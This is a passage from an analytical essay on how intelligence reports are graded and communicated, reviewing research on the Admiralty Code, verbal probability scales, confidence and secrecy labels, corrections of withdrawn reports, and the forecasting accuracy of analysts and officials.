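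Matching grades can be correct. Reliable sources usually bring true claims, so many pairs would match even if every officer judged source and claim separately, and an exercise may include few exceptions. But it is hard to believe that three quarters of the reports deserved matching grades. The officers' letter grades for sources differed from their instructor's solution about 15 percent of the time, while their number grades for claims differed about 49 percent of the time. The instructor's solution was also a judgment, but the gap suggests that officers found sources much easier to grade than claims. Kelly and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Miron, Patten and Halpin as evidence that graders may use the source's reliability as a clue to the claim's credibility, so a claim with a 60 percent chance of being true may be graded as if it had a 90 percent chance.

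Grades that bunch like this are also of little use to an analyst who has forty reports, most of them B2, and must decide which to examine first.

### How readers interpret them

Even when an officer grades a report carefully, a reader may take the grade to mean something else. In 1975 Samet gave US Army captains two tasks. In one, they saw differently graded reports of coming attacks on two camps and chose the camp more likely to be attacked. In the other, they gave a probability for each combination of the letters A to E and the numbers 1 to 5. A captain who found an A3 report more convincing than a C1 report should also have given A3 the higher probability. Kelly and colleagues report that in a third of cases the captains either contradicted themselves or gave the two grades the same probability. Counting ties somewhat overstates the inconsistency, but the vast majority of the captains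 were inconsistent at least some of the time.

Samet also found that the number, which grades credibility, mattered much more to the officers than the letter, which grades reliability. According to Icard, among 35 of the 37 officers, credibility accounted for 76.6 percent of the combined judgment and reliability for 23.4 percent. When Samet asked how likely a report with a given letter was to carry a given number, 27 of the 37 treated the two grades as strongly connected, although under doctrine they were supposed to judge each separately.

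Part of the problem is that people interpret the words that define the number grades differently. Icard cites a study by Johnson in which officers assigned probabilities to words like those in the code. Their figures ranged from 10 to 99 percent for "probable" and from 0 to 70 percent for "improbable". Wark found far more agreement, with 90 percent of respondents taking "probably" to mean 75 percent. Even so, an officer who writes a 2 can't count on the reader having the same probability in mind.

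Readers may not use all the levels either. Mandel and colleagues found that the probabilities people assigned to the grades fell into groups. A to C and 1 to 3 formed a favourable group, D, E, 4 and 5 an unfavourable one, and the two "cannot be judged" grades, F and 6, lay between them. Readers therefore seem to treat F and 6 as middling rather than as the worst grades. This can be a mistake, because a report that nobody can evaluate should leave the reader near the prior probability, which is tiny for an accident at a particular plant on a particular day.

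Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) then tested whether grades that conflict, such as A5 and E1, are harder to interpret than grades that agree, such as A1 and E5. They asked analysts twice how likely information with a given grade was to be accurate, and found that the two answers differed more when the letter and the number conflicted. If that were right, the code would work worst on the reports for which separate grades are most valuable. But the two experiments had only 57 participants in total, and the result depended on how they measured the difference between the two answers.

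Kelly and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind the earlier result, repeated the test with 74 analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and 175 people from an online panel in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six grades, one at a time. For each grade, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered most of the questions twice.

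The earlier measure tended to understate the difference between two answers when both were near 0 or 100, where people usually put A1 and E5. Kelly and colleagues used a measure that slightly overstates such differences, and the pattern changed. Among the analysts, answers were most stable for partly mismatched grades such as A3 and C1, and least stable for the matching grades A1 and E5. Among the online panel, answers were again most stable for partly mismatched grades, but matching grades were no less stable than conflicting ones. The earlier result also disappeared when the researchers applied the new measure to the 2023 data.

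A measure that penalises extreme answers will make A1 and E5 look unstable, so this result doesn't show that matching grades confuse people. The fairest comparison in the 2023 data is between C3 and the conflicting grades, A5 and E1, because people tend to rate all three near the middle. The average error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, but only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, as one would expect with so few participants.

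Their other results are firmer. In both groups, a better letter for the source and a better number for the information each raised every kind of rating, and a better number helped more when the source was good. They did not find the heavy preference for the number that Samet had reported. To compare the two scales, they paired grades that mirror each other, such as A5 with E1 and A3 with C1. The only significant difference in accuracy ratings was that analysts rated E1 somewhat above A5. On trustworthiness, however, the analysts gave the higher rating to the grade with the better source in all three pairs, and the online panel did so in two, although the question was about the information. A leader who asks "Do we trust this?" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks "Is this true?", even if the analyst is looking at the same grade.

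Samet's officers may have relied more on the number because they had plausible reports to read, while Kelly and colleagues showed people only the grades. Neither result applies directly to analysts at work, who have the report, know the subject and often have some idea who the source is. Only 62 percent of the analysts tested said they were familiar with the scales, which may partly explain why they performed so much like the public.

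### Criticisms and the practitioners' defence

In a 2019 critique, Irwin and Mandel objected to the vague labels, and also to the code's lack of a separate rating for a source's access to the fact he is reporting and its use of his past record as a substitute for evidence that his current report is true. The last two objections apply to Davit, whose nine correct reports about shipping would raise his letter grade even though he has never been inside the plant. A hostile service can also exploit the past record by giving a double agent true but harmless facts for a few years, so that he will earn an A in time for the one report that matters. The opposite mistake is to mark a source down because he belongs to a group that officers distrust, as Americans did with South Korean sources in 1950.

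The definition of an A source also combines authenticity, trustworthiness and competence, which don't always go together. Davit's cousin may really be a guard at Tarsk, and he may be honest, but he knows no chemistry. A single letter grade can't show that he has the first two qualities and lacks the third.

Practitioners who defend the code tend to value it as a habit of work. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, by pangearesearch, points out that a reader who sees B2 on a report knows before reading it that the source has a strong record, that the claim fits other reporting and that nobody has independently confirmed it. *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source*, from The OSINTion's newsletter for people who investigate using public information, argues that analysts who don't judge the source and the claim separately often merge the two judgments without noticing that they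 can conflict. A reliable source without access may be sincere but wrong, while a source with access and a motive to deceive can shape his story to mislead. On this view, the code prompts officers to ask who is speaking and whether the claim makes sense, and an officer who asks both questions gets the benefit even if another officer would have written C3 instead of B3.

This is a reasonable defence of the two questions but a weaker one of the grades. The matching pairs in the 1968 exercises suggest that many officers answered one question and copied the answer into the other column. The grades also reach people who weren't there when the officer asked the questions, and who must treat them as some sort of measurement because they have little other information.

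### Proposed replacements

Brown and Shuford (1973), in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, proposed numerical probabilities for both events and the reliability of information about them. They argued that numbers are more precise and less wordy than phrases, can appear in charts and tables, can be scored, and focus attention on events that someone can later confirm. The strongest of these arguments is that numbers can be scored. If Hall 4 turns out to make weedkiller, nobody can show that the grade C3 was wrong. But if an officer has written "60 percent" on a hundred reports and only thirty prove true, the agency knows that the officer is too trusting and can correct for it.

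The usual objection to numbers is that they look more exact than the judgment behind them. In *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017) quote a policy expert who complained of a "false sense of precision" in most rating schemes that rest on a single analyst's opinion. They were studying warnings about computer attacks, a field with no established way of stating confidence. Nearly everyone they consulted still wanted a standard code. The same objection applies to grades made of a letter and a number, since an officer can assign B2 as casually as 75 percent.

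Kantor and colleagues also asked whether a reader should become more or less worried when two organisations each report the same threat with medium confidence, and found no clear answer. Bayes' rule gives one, provided that the reports are independent and the reader knows the probability each organisation started from. Suppose both reports put the probability at 50 percent. If both organisations started at 5 percent, each found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, and together the reports raise the probability to 95 percent. If both started at 80 percent, each found evidence against the threat, and together the reports lower the probability to 20 percent. A scheme that records only the final judgment, in letters or in percentages, leaves out what the reader needs to combine the reports. For that purpose, an officer would do better to record the likelihood ratio.

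They also suggested that every report state whether it is the original report of an incident or is based on an earlier one. This would expose much circular reporting, but it would miss Davit, who spoke to two services in person and so produced two original reports.

Icard replaces the independent grades with a formal logic in which the credibility of the claim sets a starting grade and the reliability of the source then raises or lowers it. This resembles using Bayes' rule to update a prior on the source's report. Icard gives credibility the leading role because officers seem to do so, but the main evidence for this is Samet's, and Kelly and colleagues found weights much closer to equal. Even if officers did rely mostly on credibility, that wouldn't show that they should.

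Icard also connects the logic to nine message types, which combine a true, false or indeterminate claim with an honest, dishonest or imprecise source. For example, a false claim from an honest source is misinformation, and a true claim from a source who means to deceive is a "subjective lie". The types sort messages clearly once the facts are known, but when the report arrives, the officer doesn't know whether the claim is true and usually doesn't know whether the source is honest. Icard ranks an honest mistake above a true statement from a liar because the liar's intentions are bad. That may be a sensible way to rank sources for future use, but a leader who has to decide about Tarsk today would be much better off with the liar's true statement.

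Kelly and colleagues want researchers to test Icard's types and other alternatives against the Admiralty Code. They also point to less drastic remedies. Irwin and Mandel drew up a list of questions for analysts to answer when evaluating information, which would keep the part of the code that practitioners value most. Mandel and Irwin later proposed that several people grade the same information and that the agency combine their answers. This should even out much of the variation between individuals, but it can't help if they all relied on the same misleading description of the source.

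## Experiments on how readers respond to probability, confidence and secrecy

Leaders seldom see the grade on a report. They are more likely to read a phrase such as "probably" or "a serious possibility", and people can disagree widely about what such phrases mean. In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellite states was "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was jolted, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

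Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*. Since he did not ask what the phrase meant, some of that range may reflect disagreement about the Soviet threat rather than about English. Either way, they had approved the sentence without noticing that they disagreed. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark did ask about meaning, and he found agreement on "probable" and its close equivalents but little on other expressions.

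Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give phrases about probability fixed meanings. They dropped their first chart, which had eleven phrases, because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Their second had five levels between certainty and impossibility: "almost certain" for about 93 percent, "probable" for 75, "chances about even" for 50, "probably not" for 30 and "almost certainly not" for 7, with margins of 5 to 12 points. They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled that writers must never qualify it with words such as "serious" or "just".

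Kent called his opponents the poets. They thought he was giving language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers are poets too, so a writer may choose words with great care and still not get the meaning across. Kent accepted that this was true and said he deplored it.

### The American and British scales

The American and British governments both now publish scales much like Kent's. The American one is in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203). According to the UK government, British Defence Intelligence developed a yardstick in the early 2000s. The current version appears in the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

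| American term | Probability | British term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
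| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

Adjacent American ranges share endpoints, so an analyst could call 55 percent either "roughly even" or "likely". The British ranges have gaps between them, and one of the gaps contains 50 percent. A British analyst who thought Hall 4 was exactly as likely as not to be making nerve agent would have no term for that probability. The nearest term, "realistic possibility", breaks Kent's rule against modifying "possibility".

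A single term can also cover estimates that call for different decisions. An American analyst would write "unlikely" for both 24 and 42 percent. If an evacuation of Tarsk would reach half the people, the threshold for ordering it is 40 percent, so only the higher estimate would justify it.

Neither government has changed its scale recently. The latest amendment to the American directive requires annual training but does not change the terms. In July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* listed no successor to the 2015 version. ExecutiveGov reported in *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance* that the Defense Intelligence Agency was still telling analysts to follow that version that autumn. The British government had not updated its March 2025 guidance by June 2026.

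Analysts don't always use the scales, however. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst recalled that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he had written and edited used the directive's framework. He wants four broad levels instead of seven, partly because he thinks the present scale requires accuracy to within five points. It does so only near 0 and 100 percent, and broader levels would group estimates that differ even more under the same word. His recollection is more convincing than his proposal, and it fits the findings of Dhami (2018), where analysts used a wide variety of phrases, left out some of the official ones, and may not have used others as officially intended.

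Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales for probability terms from the meanings that people already gave to them. Readers understood these scales better than the ones then in use at the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. A definition on the back page does little to change how people read a term, but choosing definitions closer to ordinary usage can help.

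### Numbers against words

An agency could avoid most of the ambiguity of words like "likely" by writing "60 percent". British and American officials have preferred words because they worry about false precision, and in a 2015 memorandum the Defense Intelligence Agency told analysts not to use percentages for likelihood at all. If the officials are right, a leader who reads "65 percent" should act more readily than one who reads "likely", and should see less need to investigate further.

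Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested both predictions. They asked 208 students at the US National War College, three quarters of them military officers, to consider three invented decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Half the participants, chosen at random, read probabilities in words and the rest read them as percentages. In the rescue story, for example, analysts thought it "very likely" (80 percent), "likely" (65 percent) or an "even chance" (50 percent) that the hostages were at the suspected location. Participants rated their support for the action, and separately for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales. The researchers also tested 1,458 people recruited online, and gave the middle version of the rescue story to 199 students on a second military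 course.

| Group | Effect of numbers on support for acting |
|---|---|
| War College, all stories | 0.10 points lower (not statistically significant) |
| War College, middle version of the rescue | 0.92 points lower |
| Second military course, same version | 0.81 points lower |
| Online participants, all stories | 0.45 points lower |

Numbers did not make any of these groups more willing to act. On the second military course, average support for the rescue fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Each difference is about half a standard deviation, a substantial effect for such a small change in wording.

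Friedman and colleagues conclude that numbers make decision-makers more cautious. For officials, this overstates the results, because the effect is clear in only one version of the rescue story. That finding is more secure than the general conclusion, since it appeared in two separate groups of officials. Numbers hardly affected the War College students' responses to the drone and aid stories. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that numbers make officials reckless, but little reason to expect that numbers will generally make them more cautious.

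The numbers may also have meant something slightly different from the words. Friedman and colleagues replaced "likely" with 65 percent, whereas Kent's chart put "probable" at 75 percent. If readers took "likely" to mean 75 percent, those who saw "65 percent" had good reason to support the rescue less, because it looked less promising. More caution also isn't always better, since waiting can do more harm than acting.

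Numbers help readers understand what the writer meant. In *Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) showed 1,202 people probabilities as words, numbers or both. Readers' interpretations were closer to the official scale when they saw numbers, and adding words to the numbers did not help further. That result is partly built in, because a number gives the reader the answer, but conveying that answer is the purpose of the sentence.

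Irwin and Mandel (2023), in *Communicating Uncertainty in National Security Intelligence*, asked people which format they preferred for communicating uncertainty. The first experiment had 481 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, and the second had 624. Most of the non-experts preferred numbers. The analysts were split about evenly, although most agreed that numbers were more informative.

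The analysts' reluctance to use numbers has some basis. When Friedman and colleagues asked people to make their own estimates, those who had to use numbers expressed more unjustified certainty, and the effect was strongest among the least accurate. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman's later survey of 1,894 officials, found similar biases whether they answered in words or numbers, so numbers may not do much harm. An agency could also let analysts think in words and then convert their judgments to percentages before a leader reads them, provided the analysts check the result.

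### Confidence levels

British analysts rate their analytic confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information available, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They add a short statement explaining the rating and, where appropriate, what could raise it. The American rule that keeps confidence and likelihood in separate sentences came after senior readers complained of confusion.

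Stating probability and confidence in separate sentences may not stop readers from confusing them. In Irwin and Mandel's experiments, both analysts and non-experts regularly treated a statement about confidence as if it also described how likely the event was. Such a reader will take "a roughly even chance, low confidence" to mean that the chance is below even, which is not what the Tarsk analyst meant. Readers could easily make the same mistake with real judgments, such as the 2007 judgment, made with low confidence, that a Syrian reactor was part of a weapons programme.

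Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, argued that "confidence" combines three things a leader needs to know separately: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people could differ about the probability, and how much new information might change it. In a survey experiment with national security professionals, they described these features separately, and each had a different effect on how participants evaluated a high-stakes decision.

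This is encouraging because it suggests that officials can use the distinctions when somebody spells them out. A "low" rating merges them, though they can call for different actions. Weak evidence on Hall 4 is a reason to wait if an inspector could settle the matter by Thursday, but not if nothing better will arrive for a year. The most useful sentence in a confidence statement is therefore often about what analysts could learn and when.

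### Secret labels

The item on Tarsk also reaches the leader in a folder marked "secret". Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested in three experiments whether such a label makes people think better of the contents. In the first, people making foreign policy recommendations gave more weight to information when they believed it was secret. In the second, participants judged government documents to be of higher quality when the researchers presented them as secret rather than public. In the third, people again preferred the supposedly secret document, and they also thought better of other people's decisions when those people had used secret information.

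The researchers changed only the label, so the difference in ratings must have come from it. The readers' response is partly reasonable, because agencies go to great trouble to collect secrets, and someone who knows nothing else about two documents might guess that the secret one contains more. But a classification reflects the damage that disclosure would do, which has little to do with whether the claim is true, so Davit's report would be just as secret if his cousin had made everything up.

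The participants were not policy officials. The effect on officials could be weaker, because people who read classified papers every day have seen many dull and mistaken ones, or stronger, because they may have learned to regard public information as second-rate. The third experiment bears more directly on the public, who often hear that a government has acted on secret intelligence they cannot see. If people approve of a decision more because they are told it rests on secret intelligence, a leader with a weak case has something to gain by mentioning the secrecy and leaving out the source.

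### Reports that an agency has withdrawn

Suppose the allied service discovers its mistake about the businessman and withdraws his report after the leader has read it on three mornings. Johnson and Seifert (1994) studied a similar problem in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, using messages about a warehouse fire. Participants read that a closet had contained cans of paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. They could recall the correction, but many still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They relied on the false detail less when the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson. An agency that wants the leader to rely less on the withdrawn report should therefore offer another explanation for the sealed suits, such as that workers also wear them to handle pesticide.

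The effect seems to be small on average. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections removed most, but not all, of the influence of false information, leaving a correlation of about 0.05. Corrections worked less well if the false claim came from a credible source, people had heard it several times, or the correction came late. Intelligence summaries often meet all three conditions, so the average may understate the effect on leaders who read them.

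Lewandowsky, Stritzke and colleagues (2005) studied news reports from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that the media later retracted. They asked people in the United States, Australia and Germany which events they remembered and believed. The Australians and Germans discounted the retracted claims, while the Americans largely did not. The researchers linked the difference to suspicion about the motives for the war, which was more common in Australia and Germany. However, the study did not assign suspicion at random, and the three groups differed in many other ways, so other factors may explain the result.

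None of these three studies was designed to test officials. Intelligence officers have procedures for recalling a report, which ought to help, but a recall notice can correct only the documents, not the conclusions a leader has already drawn from them or an order the leader has already given.

### The bin Laden estimates

Even the officials who took part in Friedman's experiments were mostly colonels and civilians of similar standing, answering surveys while on a course. They did not have to order a rescue or risk losing soldiers or their jobs if it failed, and they could not question the analysts, as a president can. Friedman notes that surveys like his measure intuition rather than the judgments officials make at work. Researchers mostly have to rely on individual cases to learn how serving leaders respond to probabilities.

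In the best-known case, in the spring of 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The CIA believed that Osama bin Laden might be living there, but its evidence was circumstantial. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the agency's deputy director put the chance that he was there at 60 percent, and some analysts put it at 40. The journalist Mark Bowden reported in *The Finish* (2012) that the head of the CIA team put it at 95 percent and several other officials put it near 80. A week after the raid, Obama told a television interviewer that it had been "a 55-45 situation". In other accounts he called it a coin flip.

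He could at least see from the numbers that his advisers disagreed. If they had agreed on a phrase, as Kent's board did in 1951, "probably there" could have hidden estimates ranging from 60 to 95 percent.

Because the advisers' estimates differed, Obama had reason to look for a figure somewhere among them. The average of 95, 80, 60 and 40 percent is about 69 percent. This is a rough calculation, since it gives each figure equal weight however many people held it, but it uses what the advisers knew. Setting the chance at 50 percent because they disagreed would discard that information. Obama also could not multiply the odds together as if the four figures were independent reports, because the advisers were largely judging the same material.

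He could also ask whether the disagreement affected the decision. If the harm from a needless raid was three tenths of the harm from letting bin Laden escape, and a raid would certainly have caught him, the threshold was 30 percent. All four estimates were above that, so there was no need to settle the argument. If the threshold was 50 percent, only the lowest estimate was below it. At 70 percent the average fell just short, and it would have been very useful to find out why the team leader was so sure and the doubters were not. One of them might have known something that the others had missed, or they might have started from different priors, and he couldn't tell which from the figures alone.

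The CIA could in principle have done more checking, but it had already watched the compound for months, and every week of delay added to the risk of a leak. Asking the advisers for their reasons was quicker and carried almost no risk.

People recounted most of these figures after the raid, when they knew bin Laden had been there, and the experiments on hindsight suggest that some remembered more certainty than they had felt. One successful raid is also rather weak evidence that the team leader, who said 95 percent, had judged the intelligence better than the doubters, who said 40 percent, because bin Laden's presence was only about 2.4 times as probable on the leader's estimate as on theirs.

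## How accurate analysts and officials have been

President Obama could have weighed his advisers' estimates better if he had known how accurate each adviser's earlier estimates had been. A record of several hundred forecasts is much better evidence of an adviser's judgment than the outcome of one raid.

Researchers assess such a record for calibration and discrimination. An analyst has good calibration if her stated probabilities match how often the claims are true, so that about 70 percent of the claims she rates as 70 percent likely are true. She has good discrimination if she gives higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones. Suppose four analysts judge the same 20 claims about chemical plants, and ten of the claims are true.

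| Analyst | Claims rated more likely | Claims rated less likely | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | All 20 at 50%; 10 true | None | 0.25 |
| Ben | 10 at 90%; 9 true | 10 at 10%; 1 true | 0.09 |
| Carla | 10 at 70%; 9 true | 10 at 30%; 1 true | 0.13 |
| Tom | 10 at 90%; 6 true | 10 at 10%; 4 true | 0.33 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her estimates don't help a leader tell which claims to believe. Ben is well calibrated and also separates true claims from false ones. Carla separates them exactly as well as Ben but is underconfident, and a leader who knew her record could read her 70 percent as 90. Tom knows a little, but he is so overconfident that he scores worse than Ana. If he had said 60 and 40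 percent instead, he would have scored 0.24 with the same knowledge, slightly better than Ana.

### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic assessment unit. The analysts attached a number from 0 to 10 to most forecasts in internal versions of their reports, but the finished reports expressed the likelihoods only in words. One forecast, for example, gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

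The reports, written between 2005 and 2011, contained 3,881 judgments. Mandel and Barnes set aside explanations of past events and forecasts that began with an "if". They also dropped forecasts with words such as "could", which were too vague to be given a numerical probability, and about a fifth of the forecasts that had one, because it was unclear whether the event had happened. After a few smaller exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained. Two experts from outside the division coded the outcomes and agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts that both examined.

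The analysts' forecasts were very accurate. About 94 percent were on the correct side of 50 percent, and the average Brier score was 0.074 (lower is better). Using the overall frequency of the events as the forecast every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts tended to be underconfident, especially on harder questions and those more important to policy.

Mandel and Barnes then tried correcting the forecasts by making them more extreme, changing 75 percent to 90, for example. The typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. However, they chose and tested the correction on the same forecasts. It also turned 90 percent into certainty, which would be dangerous if the remaining 10 percent were the chance of a war. They advised other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

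Excluding the vague forecasts doesn't explain the good scores, because the Brier score rose only to 0.097 when Mandel and Barnes included them and assigned each a probability of 50 percent. Vagueness was a larger problem in their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017). They examined 3,622 forecasts and could score only 2,013, which they did by translating verbal probabilities into numbers. The scored forecasts were again accurate and underconfident. Whatever the analysts meant by the other 44 percent, a leader might have found them hard to use.

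Even the clear forecasts may have become less accurate when readers interpreted them. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that accuracy falls substantially if readers supply their own meanings for the probability words. The good Canadian scores therefore measure what the analysts meant, and ministers' understanding was probably less accurate.

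Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warned against comparing these analysts with the overconfident political experts in Tetlock's earlier research. Those experts had often forecast five or more years ahead, and many did not feel accountable for their answers. The Canadians had to defend their forecasts to managers, and 96 percent of the forecasts covered less than a year. More than half of the forecasts scored a nearly perfect 0 or 0.01, which may mean that the questions were easy. The coders rated difficulty only after the events, so hindsight could have made hard questions look easy to them.

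Mandel and Barnes addressed part of this objection in the follow-up. Forecasts marked as key judgments in the reports were as accurate as the rest, and forecasts made with near certainty, which should have been the easy ones, discriminated less well than the others. These checks make it unlikely that easy topics explain most of the skill, but they can't show how the same analysts would have done on five-year forecasts.

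Brier scores also treat a missed war and a false alarm as equally bad. Tetlock and Mellers remarked that an analyst whose only error was to miss World War III should not expect public praise. Some analysts reject scoring altogether. A paper from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, quotes some who call forecasting "a fool's errand" and others who argue that analysts who wait until they are confident will warn too late. The second objection is reasonable, but analysts can warn early and still be scored if they give the warning a low probability.

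### Officials answering surveys

Friedman found the opposite bias in his study of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials. Between 2015 and 2023, students at four military education institutions in North America and Europe estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

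When the officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true only 57 percent of the time. When they gave one a 10 percent chance, it was true 32 percent of the time. Even when they claimed certainty by answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them would have done better by answering 50 percent to everything. As with Tom, they did know something, since the statements they thought likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

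The choice of questions may have exaggerated this somewhat, because people who write quizzes tend to like surprising facts, which mislead people who reason sensibly from general knowledge. But question choice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Friedman reports that the pattern held across virtually any subset of the questions and was, if anything, stronger for forecasts.

He tested a second bias more cleanly. Some officials estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The average answers from the two groups should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the total averaged 110 percent, and it was above 100 for 244 of the pairs. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. At Tarsk, officials asked whether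 Hall 4 is making nerve agent would therefore tend to give that a slightly higher chance than officials asked whether it is making weedkiller. The bias averages only about five points per question, far less than the 33-point gap at 90 percent, and a leader can reduce it by asking for the chances of both.

Officials can also be overconfident when they dismiss a report, and this can matter more when the threshold for action is low. A fully effective evacuation of Tarsk was justified if the chance of nerve agent was above 20 percent. An official who put that chance at 90 percent would favour evacuating, and would still be right if the true figure were 57 percent. An official who put it at 10 percent would oppose evacuating, and would be wrong if the true figure were 32 percent.

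Friedman also showed a random group of officials a short account of how overconfident earlier participants had been. They spent about two minutes on it, and their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not seen it. Nearly all of the improvement came from claiming less certainty, but the group still did worse than a person who always says 50 percent. The officials answered the survey straight after reading the account, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts.

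### Why the two results differ

An analyst drafted each Canadian forecast, a manager reviewed it, and other experts often commented on it. The officials in Friedman's survey answered alone, and many did not work on the subjects it covered. Friedman suggests that organisations may correct their members' overconfidence, and even overcorrect it, which would explain how overconfident individuals could produce underconfident reports.

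Some evidence suggests that working together improves accuracy. Tetlock (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, reports on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Those who worked in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons were more accurate, as were those with training in probability. But Friedman cites other research in which groups of like-minded people became more extreme, so a team that already expects nerve agent may become more certain of it.

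Editing can't be the whole answer either. Many people review American National Intelligence Estimates, yet according to Friedman's summary, Nicholas Miller studied 199 of their judgments on nuclear proliferation and found that the early ones were quite overconfident, though later ones improved. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by American analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

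Stastny and Lehner also compared intelligence reports with a prediction market in which intelligence staff forecast the same events. To score the reports, they had readers estimate the probabilities the reports implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* argues that these estimates closely followed the readers' own opinions, so they may not have measured the reports at all. The readers' personal forecasts, made alone, were as accurate as the market's, so a group forecast isn't always better than a well-informed individual's.

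The Canadian analysts also chose what to forecast and how to word it, while Friedman's officials had to answer whatever he asked. An analyst who knows too little about a question can leave it out of a report or say only that something "could" happen. Because the studies differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show how much each difference matters.

A leader needs to know who produced an estimate before correcting it. Friedman advises people to treat what they think is likely as closer to 60 percent than 90 percent, and to discount other people's advice in the same way. This is sensible for a colleague's quick answer in a meeting, but it would have made the Canadian reports less accurate because they were already too cautious.

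### Presidents and estimates of Soviet strength

An agency's errors can also depend on who reads its reports. Latham's *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting* compares secret American Cold War estimates of Soviet long-range bombers and missiles with figures that independent researchers published in 2003. The estimates exaggerated Soviet missile strength under Eisenhower, understated it under Johnson, and mostly exaggerated it again from Nixon onwards.

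Latham proposes that analysts pander even when no one orders them to. A president who believes that the Soviet Union is dangerous will think better of an intelligence director who reports that it is, because the president expects a competent director to reach that conclusion. A director who wants to keep the job then has a reason to slant doubtful evidence that way. George Carver of the CIA thought he had ruined his career when he gave President Johnson unwelcome figures on Communist strength in Vietnam, but Johnson thanked him. Analysts may hold back bad news out of fear even when the president would accept it.

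To test the idea, Latham measured how hawkish each president was, partly from defence speeches the president gave before receiving secret information. More hawkish presidents received higher estimates relative to the true numbers. A one standard deviation increase in hawkishness was associated with an overestimate about 60 weapons larger for each weapon type. The link was stronger for forecasts, which are harder to check.

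The study has about 300 estimates but only seven presidents, and a president's ideology in this data doesn't change while he is in office. Anything else that differed between the seven presidencies could therefore produce the same pattern. For example, tension between the superpowers might both help hawks win elections and make analysts more fearful. Latham controlled for tension using the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close a group of atomic scientists thinks the world is to catastrophe. The link held when he measured errors in numbers of weapons, but it was no longer statistically significant when he measured them as percentages of the true total. The pattern is consistent with pandering, but seven presidents are too few to establish that pandering caused it.

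### What leaders read and rely on

Accurate estimates help only if leaders use them. American agencies were already surveying their readers in 1982, but a leader may like a report because it agrees with him, which is the incentive Latham describes. Paul Avey and Michael Desch (2014) asked current and former senior American security officials about academic research. The officials said they followed it regularly but often found the more technical work unhelpful. Their accounts of their own reading can't show what changed their minds, and the survey did not test their use of secret reports.

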